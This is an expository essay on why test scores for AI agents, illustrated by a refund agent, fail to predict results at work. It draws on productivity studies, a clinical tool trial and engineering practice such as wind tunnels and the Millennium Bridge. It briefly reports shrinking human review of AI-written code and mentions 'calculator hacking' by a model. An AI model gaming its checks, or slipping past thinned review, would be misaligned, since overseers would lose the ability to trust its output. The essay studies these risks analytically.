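Two retailers could buy the same version of a refund agent, get the same score on the same 500 cases, and still see very different results, because the agent is only one part of the workflow. Work can pile up at a step that the agent doesn't handle. Staff may check its output more or less closely as they get used to it. Customers and colleagues may ask for different things once they know what it can do, and the retailer may reorganise the work around it.

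### Work that piles up elsewhere

Suppose staff at the first retailer draft 10 decisions a day on disputed refunds, and a supervisor, who must approve each one, has time for 12. The retailer then brings in an agent that produces 30 drafts a day. The supervisor can approve only 12, so finished work rises by 20% although drafting has tripled. The other 18 drafts join a queue each day. After 20 working days the queue holds 360 drafts, which would take her 30 days to review. The second retailer has enough supervisors to approve 40 decisions a day, so the same agent raises finished work there by 200%.

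A faster agent would not help the first retailer any further, but a more accurate one might. If the supervisor throws away a fifth of the drafts as unusable, her 12 reviews yield only 9.6 finished decisions a day, fewer than the staff managed without the agent. Raising the share of usable drafts from 80% to 90% would increase that to 10.8. She would also finish only 9.6 a day if every draft were usable but took 25% longer to check than a colleague's, and a test that scores only correctness would not measure the extra checking time.

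Software development shows a similar pattern. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined AI usage logs with the records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers over the same period. Commits, which are saved changes to code, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive coding agents, and by 180% with autonomous ones. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's account of the study. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not increase.

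Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to human bottlenecks further down the line. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can take the other's place. At zero the two are needed in fixed proportions, like drafts and approvals in the refund example, and the higher the number, the more easily AI can do without people. In the standard formula with an elasticity of 0.25, and with equal weights for illustration, AI effort A and human effort H produce output

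Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If A and H both start at 1, tripling A raises output by 24%. Even unlimited A would raise it by only 26% unless people also did more. Different weights would change this limit but not remove it. However, the estimate describes how software firms worked during the study, and the calculation changes if a firm gives some of the human steps to AI.

### When reviewers can't keep up

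The supervisor with 360 drafts in her queue will probably not keep reading each one as carefully as before. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens in this situation. It covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company and 196,212 pull requests, which are code changes submitted for others to review, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

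The company reached that point in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To isolate the effect of AI from other changes in those months, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same calendar month. In their main estimate, AI raised output by about 50% at the level of use in April 2026. The increase was about 12% when a developer first adopted the tools and grew with use. The size of the effect is uncertain, since two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

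The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many developers reviewed them. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total had also tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Meanwhile, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also wrote less when they did review. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and reviewers approved most of the rest without comment.

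He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Or the faults may not have been found yet, because these measures miss incidents, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain.

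In the refund example, suppose that 10% of the agent's drafts contain a mistake and that the supervisor catches 80% of them when she reads 12 drafts a day. About one mistake then gets through every four days. If she skims all 30 drafts to clear the queue and catches only 30% of the mistakes, about two get through each day. That is nearly nine times as many, although the agent's error rate in the test would be 10% in both cases.

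Reviewers can also become stricter. At the software company, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than the same developers' other work of similar size, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers were checking them more closely, not finding more to send back. These comparisons are correlational, and AI-written changes may differ from the others in ways the researchers didn't measure.

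*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for the same trend in 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations. Among pull requests with no traces of AI, the share reviewed by someone other than the author held steady at about 80%. Among pull requests with such traces, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few prolific people whose work gets little review. For a group the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, to below 30%. This group's rate was evidently already lower than other people's in early 2024, so agents don't account for the whole difference.

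### The same tool in different workplaces

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in an unusual kind of workplace, where AI tools made tasks take 19% longer. The developers had an average of five years' experience with their projects, which averaged ten years old and more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Because the developers defined the tasks first, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting one job into three.

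Becker and colleagues found evidence that these surroundings contributed to the slowdown. Developers lost more time on the tasks they knew best, and they said the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. With 16 developers, the trial was too small to show how much each factor mattered.

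In the software company's records, He and colleagues found a similar contrast. They estimate that adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. Still, a firm with mostly old code would be unwise to expect the same results from a tool as a firm with mostly new code. Much the same is true of a retailer that has accumulated 15 years of unwritten exceptions to its refund rules.

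Staff may not notice whether AI saves time in their workplace. Before the METR trial, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed that it had cut it by 20%, when it had actually slowed them down. Experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times, so they weren't bad at estimating in general, but they misjudged whether AI helped. A retailer that runs a pilot and then asks its staff whether the agent saved time could therefore be told that it did when it had slowed them down.

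METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new recruits (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. It believes the true speed-up is likely to be larger.

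Results can differ widely even among colleagues using the same tool. In a prototype analysis, METR (2026) used a language model to review 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, a coding agent, and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Compared with the time actually spent, the estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to about 13 times across the seven staff. These figures cover only tasks for which people chose to use the agent, and they might never have started some of those tasks without it.

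### People ask for different things

When a tool speeds up one kind of work, people do more of it. METR (2026) illustrates the effect with an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The original four documents and four pull requests now take six hours, so the engineer is 33% more productive on the old tasks. If the engineer still divides the day equally, they produce four documents and eight pull requests. That work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the gain on the new tasks is 50%. The gain in value is somewhere between these figures, because the extra pull requests are usually worth less than the first four.

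The gap between the two figures grows as the tool improves. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones. Under METR's example formula for value, the gain is 124%. A test on last year's cases corresponds to the figure for old tasks, so it leaves out whatever the firm gains from work that wasn't worth doing before. Reading the logs after a year of use corresponds to the figure for new tasks, which overstates the tool's benefit.

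METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about both speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Few of the people METR contacted by email replied, and METR suspects that some of the answers are too high. Still, respondents reported smaller gains in value than in speed, as the engineer's example would lead us to expect.

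Changes in demand can also lower an agent's success rate. Suppose the refund agent handles 90% of simple requests well and 60% of disputed ones. If the test uses old requests, 20% of which were disputed, the agent scores 84%. But an agent that answers within seconds at any hour may attract disputes that customers would not have raised with a person. If disputes grow to half of all requests, the success rate falls to 75%, even though the agent handles each type of request as well as before.

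The retailer may be serving more people properly even as its success rate falls, because some of the new disputes may come from customers with a fair claim who used to give up. Others may come from people who have learned which false stories the agent accepts. The retailer can't predict the mix from last year's requests, because nobody had a reason to write the new ones then.

### Rebuilding the job around the tool

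Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, measured the effect of changing how it rolled out a tool, AI Consult, while the model stayed the same. AI Consult only reads the patient's record and comments on it, and the clinician makes every decision, so it is not an agent in the full sense.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of a clinical decision support tool. The first gave advice when a clinician pressed a button. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases, scored 85 of the responses four or five out of five, and found no unsafe responses. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. A buyer who saw only the audit would have expected more from the tool.

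The second version ran in the background during every visit. It showed a green mark when it found no problem, a yellow one for advice, and a red alert that the clinician had to acknowledge before going on. Penda tested it with its own staff before release and changed a good deal. The designers had first planned to run it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also showed nothing when they found no problem, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

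From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. The study covered 39,849 visits, and doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 of them for errors. Penda provided training at the start but didn't press anyone to use the tool during the first month. In that month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as the others would have if they had been able to see the alerts.

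Penda then began what the study calls active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others. Managers sent each clinician their figure for unresolved red alerts alongside their peers' figures. Penda also asked clinicians who usually wrote up visits afterwards to do so while the patient was still there, since advice that arrives after the patient has collected the medicine is of little use. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

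The table gives the reduction in errors among clinicians with the tool, relative to those without it.

| Kind of error | First month | During active deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

About two-thirds of the eventual reduction in treatment errors appeared only after the first month, with GPT-4o as the default model in both periods. This later improvement can't all be attributed to the coaching, because during the first month Penda's engineers also rewrote parts of the software that had become slow, and the clinicians had time to get used to it. Penda randomised who got the tool but not who got the coaching, so the study can't separate these causes. Chance may also have contributed. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.07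 for the change in the effect on treatment errors, and the effect on the choice of tests got slightly smaller.

The clinicians who had the tool also apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before it could point them out. The share of their visits in which the tool's first response was a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while the share in the other group did not fall much. But the tenth of clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse towards the end, so the average hides some whom the coaching didn't help.

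It is less clear whether patients benefited. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More than 60% of patients didn't answer the follow-up call. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study, and several researchers work for OpenAI or Penda. But the random assignment and the blinded doctors limit how much that could have affected the ratings.

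### What a test could have included

Testing the agent together with the people around it could have revealed some of these effects. The first retailer could have given its supervisor 50 of the agent's drafts, including a few with deliberate mistakes, and measured how long she took and how many mistakes she caught. That would have revealed the limit of 12 a day before the retailer paid for 30. Penda found the badly timed alerts this way, in trials with its own staff. Those trials missed the slowness, which appeared only when many clinicians used the tool at once. Penda discovered it by watching them work, but a test with a realistic number of simultaneous users would probably have caught it.

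Simulations can include an organisation's limits if the designer knows about them. *Vending-Bench* (2025) has agents run a simulated vending machine over a long period, with a separate agent doing the physical work. Each task is simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorates as the run goes on, so the benchmark is a reasonable check on whether an agent can keep a business going at all. *AutoVend* (2026) makes the organisation harder to manage, with 20 machines in factories, offices and other places, a shared warehouse, and a charge for every visit to restock. Four of the five agents it tested did worse than a simple rule for ordering stock, which a firm would have missed if it had compared the agents only with one another.

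Customers who share what they learn and staff who forget things can both change an agent's results, even if nobody changes their mind about the agent. In a real shop, regular customers may find out which excuses earn a discount and tell their friends. A simulation can reproduce this only if its customers remember earlier dealings and talk to one another, and the designer still has to guess how quickly the news would spread. Forgetfulness among staff, as in the Cairo lamp project, is easier to simulate once someone has observed it.

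Other effects appear only after months of real use because people are responding to the agent's record. At the software company, output per developer rose with accumulated use and took about nine months to double. A two-week pilot would have caught little more than the first 12%. A supervisor who has approved 2,000 good drafts in a row has a reason to skim that she didn't have on the first day, and no test can give her that experience without taking as long. The same is true of customers who change their requests and developers who no longer want to do certain tasks without AI.

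The retailer can still calculate how many mistakes would get through if its supervisor kept catching 80% of them or slipped to 30%, even though it doesn't know which will happen. If two wrong decisions a day would be tolerable, it doesn't need to forecast her behaviour very precisely. If two a day would be ruinous, it could limit the agent to 12 drafts a day or hire another supervisor before the queue builds up.

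## How engineers select designs by simulation and prototype

Engineers choose a design for a wing or bridge before anyone uses it, and the choice usually turns out well. Like the retailer, they rely on models, simulations and test rigs. The retailer can expect similar results if the reasons these methods work for wings and bridges also apply to an agent.

### Trial by substitute

Suppose a firm needs a wing for a small aircraft. Its engineers sketch 200 shapes, rule out 150 by hand calculation, simulate the other 50 on a computer, test the best five in a wind tunnel and build one. They reject the other 199 during these stages, when a failed design costs little and hurts nobody.

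Walter Vincenti gives a similar account of design in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). He did research in supersonic wind tunnels before becoming a historian, and he rejected the idea that engineering is only applied science, according to the Society for the History of Technology's *Walter Vincenti*. His account draws on the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued that all genuine gains in knowledge come from "blind variation and selective retention", in which people try variations and keep the ones that work (McCarty, *the blind man's knowing*, 2003).

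Campbell used "blind" to mean that people lack adequate guidance, not that they act at random. Vincenti compares the researcher to a blind man walking down an unfamiliar street with a cane. The man knows where he wants to go but learns where the kerb is only when the cane hits it. The cane also takes knocks his legs would otherwise take, just as a wind tunnel spares a test pilot from danger. Campbell extended the idea to thought, which *The Development and Functioning of Thought* describes as substitute trial and error.

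*Universal Selection Theory* acknowledges that a theory like Campbell's can be worded so that it is true by definition. A designer needs a narrower, testable claim that the substitute rejects designs that would fail in service and keeps those that would succeed. Laboratory screens for new drugs, discussed earlier, often do this badly, but wind tunnels do it well for many designs, for reasons engineers understand.

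### Why a wind tunnel works

A wind tunnel blows air past a model that stays still. The flow around the model depends on the balance between the air's inertia, which keeps it moving in a straight line, and its viscosity, which makes neighbouring layers of air drag on each other. The Reynolds number measures this balance:

Re = ρVL/μ,

where ρ is the density of the air, V its speed relative to the wing, L the length of the wing from front to back, and μ the viscosity.

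At speeds well below that of sound, engineers can write the equation of motion for air with distances in wing lengths and speeds in multiples of V. It then becomes

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + (1/Re)∇²u,

where u is the velocity of the air and p its pressure. The left side is the air's acceleration, and the right side contains the forces from pressure and viscosity. The size of the wing, the speed and the kind of fluid enter the equation only through Re. Two wings of the same shape, set at the same angle, therefore have the same pattern of flow if their Reynolds numbers match.

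On a one-tenth scale model, L is ten times smaller, so ρV/μ has to be ten times larger. For an aircraft that flies at 60 metres per second, raising the speed alone would mean running the tunnel at 600, far above the speed of sound, where air behaves differently. Engineers can instead compress the air to ten atmospheres, which makes it ten times denser and barely changes its viscosity, and run the tunnel at 60 metres per second. The speed of sound also stays almost the same, so the Mach number (the air's speed divided by the speed of sound), which matters for faster aircraft, matches too.

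The engineers then convert the forces. Drag is C × ½ρV²A, where ρ is the air's density, V is its speed relative to the wing, A is the wing's area, and C is a coefficient that is the same for both wings. At the same airspeed, the air around the model is ten times denser but the model's area is a hundred times smaller, so its drag is a tenth of the real wing's. If the engineers measure 80 newtons on the model, they can expect about 800 on the real wing. They also allow for the effects of surface roughness and the tunnel walls on the measurement.

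The conversion from model to aircraft works because the same physical laws govern both and don't change between the test and the first flight. Engineers still have to find out how well their theory describes a given kind of wing. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, Vincenti recalls a project from 1946 to 1948 in which his team measured 19 related wings in one of the first two American supersonic tunnels large enough for the work, and also analysed their performance theoretically. Comparing theory with measurement across a family of shapes helps designers learn when they can rely on calculation alone.

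### Parts, loads and margins

Engineers can often test parts separately and combine the results. In the 1930s, nobody could calculate the drag that depends on a wing's cross-section. According to passages from Vincenti's book in *eng qua eng*, an online collection of writing by engineers, researchers tested whole wings in a wind tunnel and subtracted the effects of the wing's outline, which they could calculate. The remaining data described the cross-section, and designers could use them for other wings.

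Testing parts separately fails when the parts affect each other strongly. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, developed a metal cover called a cowling that reduced the drag of aircraft engines. NASA's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling* explains that the cowling's benefit depended heavily on the shape of the aircraft behind it, so each aircraft needed a custom fit. The cowling could therefore have reduced drag less on a buyer's aircraft than it had on NACA's test aircraft.

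Engineers also need to know the loads a design will carry. They can weigh a bridge deck, estimate the weight of a crowd and look up wind records. They allow for error with a factor of safety. If a beam has to carry 100 tonnes and the engineer uses a factor of 1.5, the calculated strength must be at least 150 tonnes. The beam still holds if its real strength is a third lower than calculated, or if the load is 50% higher than expected. The factor helps only with loads that the engineer included in the calculation.

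### When to trust a model

A computer simulation of a wing can be wrong because the program solves its equations badly, or because the equations don't describe the real wing. Engineers use verification to check for the first problem and validation to check for the second. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines verification as determining how far a model complies with its specification, and validation as determining how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. A model can therefore be valid for one use and not for another.

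The refund sandbox needs both checks. If its designers specified that a $30 payment reduces a $100 balance to $70, verification checks that it does. Suppose they also specified one notice per returned parcel, but the real warehouse sometimes sends three. The sandbox could pass every verification test and still model the warehouse poorly. The designers could find this mistake only by comparing the sandbox with the warehouse's records.

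NASA requires its teams to record a simulation model's domain of validation, the range of inputs for which its results agree well enough with reality or an accepted stand-in. Anyone who uses the model outside this range must attach a warning giving the limit, how far they exceeded it and the likely consequences. Teams must also record which changes to the real system would make the model obsolete. NASA wrote the original standard partly in response to findings from the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

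A stretched metal rod shows why the range of tested loads matters. Up to a certain load, the rod lengthens in proportion to the force, so a straight line fits the measurements. Beyond that load, the metal yields and the rod stretches much further than the line predicts. Taking more measurements below that load would not correct the prediction for higher loads.

How much checking a simulation needs depends on the decision it informs. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) addresses this in V&V 40, its standard for medical devices. According to ASME's *Modeling and Simulation*, a model's credibility should match how heavily a decision relies on it and how serious a wrong decision would be. The retailer could accept a rough simulation if staff approve every refund and the test only helps it choose between two suppliers. It would need much stronger evidence if the same simulation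 were its only reason for letting an agent pay customers unsupervised.

Pathmanathan (2024) notes in *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* that the V&V 40 standard implicitly assumes a good referent, or basis for comparison, from well-controlled laboratory tests planned in advance. An engineer can run such a test on a heart valve by pumping fluid through it on a bench. A retailer can test its order system under similarly controlled conditions, but it can't control its customers that way.

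Adjusting a model until it gives the expected answer does not validate it. *eng qua eng* quotes a study of structural engineers in which one engineer, Kevin, worked out his answers by approximate methods and then set up his computer model to reproduce them. Kevin had years of experience to support his approximations. A retailer that keeps changing its simulated customers until the agent's success rate looks right has no such support, and it learns nothing new from the match.

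### The Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge across the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000 and closed two days later. According to Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, by two of the bridge's engineers at the firm Arup, up to 100,000 people crossed on the first day, with as many as 2,000 on the bridge at a time. When the bridge was crowded, the deck swung sideways so much that people had trouble walking and held on to the railings. Arup's *The Millennium Bridge* reports sideways movement of up to 100 millimetres each way. The bridge's vertical movement was as the designers had predicted.

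The designers had left out how walkers respond to a deck that moves sideways. A person's sideways push is about a tenth of the vertical one. Engineers commonly assumed that the sideways pushes of people walking out of step would cancel, as Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) explain in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*. They list about 30 bridges that crowds have set swaying sideways, including a German footbridge reported in 1972. Some engineers had described the effect before 2000, but according to Ingenia, nobody had measured the force in a way that designers could use.

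Arup therefore had people walk on moving platforms in two university laboratories, and then brought crowds onto the bridge itself, starting with 100 people in July 2000. The engineers calculated the walkers' force from the measured movement and found that it was proportional to the sideways speed of the deck:

F = kV.

Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, suggest 300 newton-seconds per metre for k. When the deck moves sideways at 0.1 metres per second, each walker therefore pushes it with an average force of 30 newtons in the direction it is moving. Faster sway produces a larger push, which increases the sway further.

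Damping, the loss of energy through friction and similar effects, works against this. It opposes the movement with a force of 4πcfMV, where f is the number of sways per second and M is the effective moving mass. The damping ratio c is the damping as a share of the amount that would just prevent the deck from swinging back and forth. N walkers push with a total force of aNkV, where a is about 0.5 for a span that bends in a single curve, because people near the ends feel less movement. The two forces are equal when

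N = 4πcfM/(ak).

The sway dies away with fewer walkers than this, but with more it can keep growing until people can no longer walk normally. The speed V cancels out, so the limit does not depend on how much the bridge is already moving. An engineer who watched half the critical number of people cross together, a thousand times over, would see a steady bridge each time and learn nothing about how it would behave under a full crowd. Low and Burnton add that the sway did not always start at once when the crowd exceeded the limit, so a brief test could miss it even with enough people.

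The formula also shows how much damping the repair needed. The centre span is 144 metres long and 4 metres wide, weighs about 2 tonnes per metre and has a slowest sway of 0.49 cycles per second. Arup allowed for two people per square metre, or 1,152 people on that span. The required damping ratio is then about 19.5%, assuming half the span's mass moves, which is close to the just over 20% reported in Ingenia. *Damper Retrofit of the London Millennium Footbridge*, by Taylor, gives about 0.5% for the original bridge. An ordinary safety factor of two on the damping would only have doubled the number of people the bridge could hold, and that number needed to increase about fortyfold.

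Arup considered stiffening the bridge until it swayed too fast for walkers to add to the movement. That would have meant tripling the frequency of the slowest sway, which required at least nine times the stiffness and a good deal of extra structure. The engineers chose instead to install 37 dampers, which work somewhat like the shock absorbers in a car. They simulated the repair before installing it, and in January 2002 they had 700 people walk across, and then 2,000. The bridge reopened in February.

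The repair's calculated and measured effects can be compared. When a steady rhythmic force pushes a structure at its natural frequency, the structure moves 1/(2c) times as far as it would under a constant force of the same size, where c is the damping ratio. Raising c from 0.5% to 20% lowers this multiplier from 100 to 2.5, a fortyfold reduction. Taylor reports that the peak sideways acceleration fell from 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, to 0.006 g, a reduction of about 42 times.

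The match between 40 and 42 is closer than the calculation's assumptions justify. The formula assumes a force of fixed size, but the walkers' force grew with the sway, and people stopping limited the opening-day peak. Taylor also heads the company that made the dampers. The test with 2,000 people is much better evidence that the repair worked than this match is.

Belykh and colleagues argue that people fall into step because the bridge sways. Engineers at first thought the reverse, that the sway grew because people fell into step. When two people put down opposite feet at the same moment, their sideways pushes can cancel. If the deck then moves left, one person's leg leans further from the vertical and pushes harder, while the other's leg straightens and pushes less. The pushes no longer cancel, and the difference acts in the direction of the movement, so people who never walk in step can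 make the bridge sway.

The repair worked even though the first explanation was probably wrong, because Arup had measured the force walkers exert on a moving deck and designed the dampers for it. Similarly, the retailer may not need to know why customers react to its agent as they do if it can measure how they react. It can't measure this with last year's requests, because those customers weren't reacting to the agent.

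The refund agent could have a similar threshold. Suppose each false claim it pays leads, on average, to r more successful false claims, because the customer tries again or tells friends. Ten initial claims then grow to a total of 10/(1 − r), which is 20 if r is 0.5 and 100 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the number keeps growing until somebody intervenes. A replay of old requests would show only the first ten. The retailer could lower r by limiting how many refunds a customer can get without review, even if it can't predict which false story will spread.

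### How agents compare

The table sets the conditions that help engineers against those the retailer faces.

| Condition | Wing or bridge | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling from test to use | Reynolds number and similar rules | No known rule |
| Stability | Physical laws stay the same | Models, tools and policies change |
| Separate parts | Often testable alone, with corrections | One part's errors change the next part's task |
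| Loads | Mostly measured | Known for past requests, may shift in response to the agent |
| Safety margin | Extra strength or damping | Spending limits and human approval |
| Copies | Vary in materials and workmanship | Identical if the supplier changes nothing |
| Repeated trials | Expensive at full size | Cheap |
| Replaying a failure | Usually difficult | Easy for software, not for people |

The retailer's biggest disadvantage is probably that it has no scaling rule. An engineer can use the Reynolds number to work out which differences between model and aircraft matter and which cancel out. No similar number exists for simulated customers, so the retailer may match real customers' spelling and politeness and still not know whether it has matched what affects the refund.

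Predicting results between tested cases is also harder with a language model. An engineer who has tested a wing at 40 and 60 metres per second, well below the speeds where the airflow starts to behave differently, is unlikely to be surprised by the result at 50. Small changes in a request can affect a language model's behaviour much more, as Angell and colleagues found when they reworded harmful requests. A domain of validation written as "refunds under $200, in English" therefore gives weaker assurance than one written as a range of air speeds.

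A retailer can't make an agent 50% stronger, but it can limit the damage the agent does. If software outside the agent blocks any refund above $200, then 30 wrong payments in a month cost at most $6,000, however badly the agent reasons. Like a factor of safety, this limit allows for errors the retailer has not predicted, but it doesn't help a customer whose valid refund the agent refuses.

In other respects the retailer is better off than the bridge designer, because it can test the exact agent it plans to use and simulate only the agent's surroundings. A wind tunnel test uses real air but only a model of the wing. Low and Burnton report that designers often can't find reliable figures for a footbridge's own damping, and so can't be sure how many people it will hold.

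That advantage depends on the supplier. Unlike a finished bridge, an agent can change overnight if the supplier replaces the model behind it. The software that runs the model can also affect the agent's behavior, as OpenAI suspected after its poor forecast of calculator hacking. The retailer would have to keep the same model version, instructions and tools, and repeat its tests whenever any of them changed.

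The retailer can also run thousands of cases in a night, which gives it precise estimates for common failures, though its ability to rule out rare ones is still limited. If the refund agent pays $130 for a $100 pair of boots, the retailer can restore the order to its earlier state and run the case another hundred times. It can then change one sentence of the agent's instructions and run the case a hundred times more. Few bridge engineers can investigate a failure so cheaply. Arup's final test needed 2,000 volunteers, food and drink, and rescue boats on the river.

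Some of these advantages disappear when people are part of the system. Engineers can reset the agent and the order database to the same state, but they can't make a real customer forget an earlier conversation. Passages from Vincenti in *eng qua eng* describe a pilot and an aircraft as a single system, in which the pilot constantly responds to what the aircraft does. Testing an agent without its customers and supervisor leaves out part of the system, just as testing an aircraft without its pilot does.

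### Engineers learn from use too

This comparison may make engineering look more predictable than it is, because engineers also rely on experience in service. Aircraft designers, for example, took three decades to agree, by the end of the 1920s, that an aircraft should be stable but not so stable that a pilot struggles to control it. Vincenti argues that they could not have found this balance without extensive flying. He also describes how too much attention to one slow oscillation misled the field for a quarter of a century, and treats this as a warning against using theory uncritically.

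Sometimes engineers build an aircraft mainly to learn from it. In its annual report for 1954, quoted in a history published by NASA, the NACA justified a series of research aircraft as tools for gathering information about flight near the speed of sound. Structural engineers have even less chance to test their designs. According to the study of them in *eng qua eng*, they can usually check a design only by waiting to see whether the finished building stands.

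Engineers, like developers of AI agents, need experience in use as well as tests. However, what engineers learn from one design in use often applies to the next. After the Millennium Bridge, other designers had a formula they could use before building anything. At Singapore's Changi Airport, engineers studied a 140-metre steel footbridge and predicted that crowds would make it vibrate too much. When 150 volunteers walked on it, the sideways movement grew steadily but stayed at about a tenth of the worst on the Millennium Bridge, according to *Long span steel pedestrian bridge at Singapore Changi Airport*.

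Even in engineering, lessons from one project don't always carry over to others. The designers of the Millennium Bridge had no usable measurement of an effect that somebody had reported 28 years earlier. Knowing about sideways sway also didn't make every new footbridge safe from it. Belykh and colleagues describe the Squibb Park Bridge in Brooklyn, which opened in 2013 and was designed to bounce a little. It began to bounce and sway more than intended, closed for repairs, reopened in 2017 and was gone by the end of 2019.

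Engineers also don't always know how far a lesson extends. The crowd tests in London covered sways of 0.48 to 1.03 cycles per second. Low and Burnton propose using the same value of k for anything below 1.3 cycles per second, but they call this provisional and ask for more tests. They tell readers that they have gone beyond the domain of validation, much as NASA requires.

A retailer's knowledge of its own systems can accumulate over the years, as an engineer's knowledge of bridges does, but much of what it knows about a particular model may go out of date when the supplier replaces that model. If the refund agent paid three times because the warehouse sent three notices for one parcel, the retailer can put triple notices in its sandbox and test every later agent against them. The lesson holds as long as the warehouse works that way. But if the agent paid because it misread one customer's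 phrase, the next model may read that phrase correctly and misread another.

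## Shadow running and limited release

The retailer therefore has to check each new agent against live work. It can do this in steps, the first of which puts no customer at risk.

In shadow running, the agent receives each refund request as it arrives, but staff decide the case as usual and nobody acts on the agent's output. The agent works with this week's customers, policy and order records, which it wouldn't see in a replay of last month's requests. If it reads from the live order system, it also encounters delays and outages. The retailer can measure what each request costs and whether the agent keeps up on a busy Monday.

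Shadow running shows little about what happens after the agent's first action. If the agent would have asked the customer with the split boots for a photograph, but the employee refunds her, nobody finds out whether she would have sent one. The order system also won't reflect the agent's own refunds, as in any read-only test.

The retailer also has to decide what counts as a correct answer. Suppose the agent and the staff disagree on 12% of requests. A senior colleague reviews those cases without knowing who made which decision and sides with the agent in half of them. The agent is then as accurate as the staff, although someone looking only at the 88% agreement rate might have thought it was worse. The review would miss any request on which the agent and the staff made the same mistake.

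### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals call shadow running a silent trial. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes a lack of local evidence about how medical AI performs. Silent trials can supply that evidence. At Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, researchers had a model predict how long each heart patient would stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports the results for 1,052 admissions over six months. The model made each prediction on admission, clinicians never saw it, and the researchers later compared it with the actual stay. An agent's refund decisions are harder to check this way, because the retailer only sees how customers respond to what the staff decided.

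*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development, including several silent trials. A model for a children's kidney condition did markedly worse in its first silent trial than in earlier tests. A model that helps doctors decide when to order blood cultures performed consistently in another silent trial. The researchers in that trial tracked contaminated samples, admissions and the mix of patients as well as the model's accuracy, which helps explain any change in accuracy.

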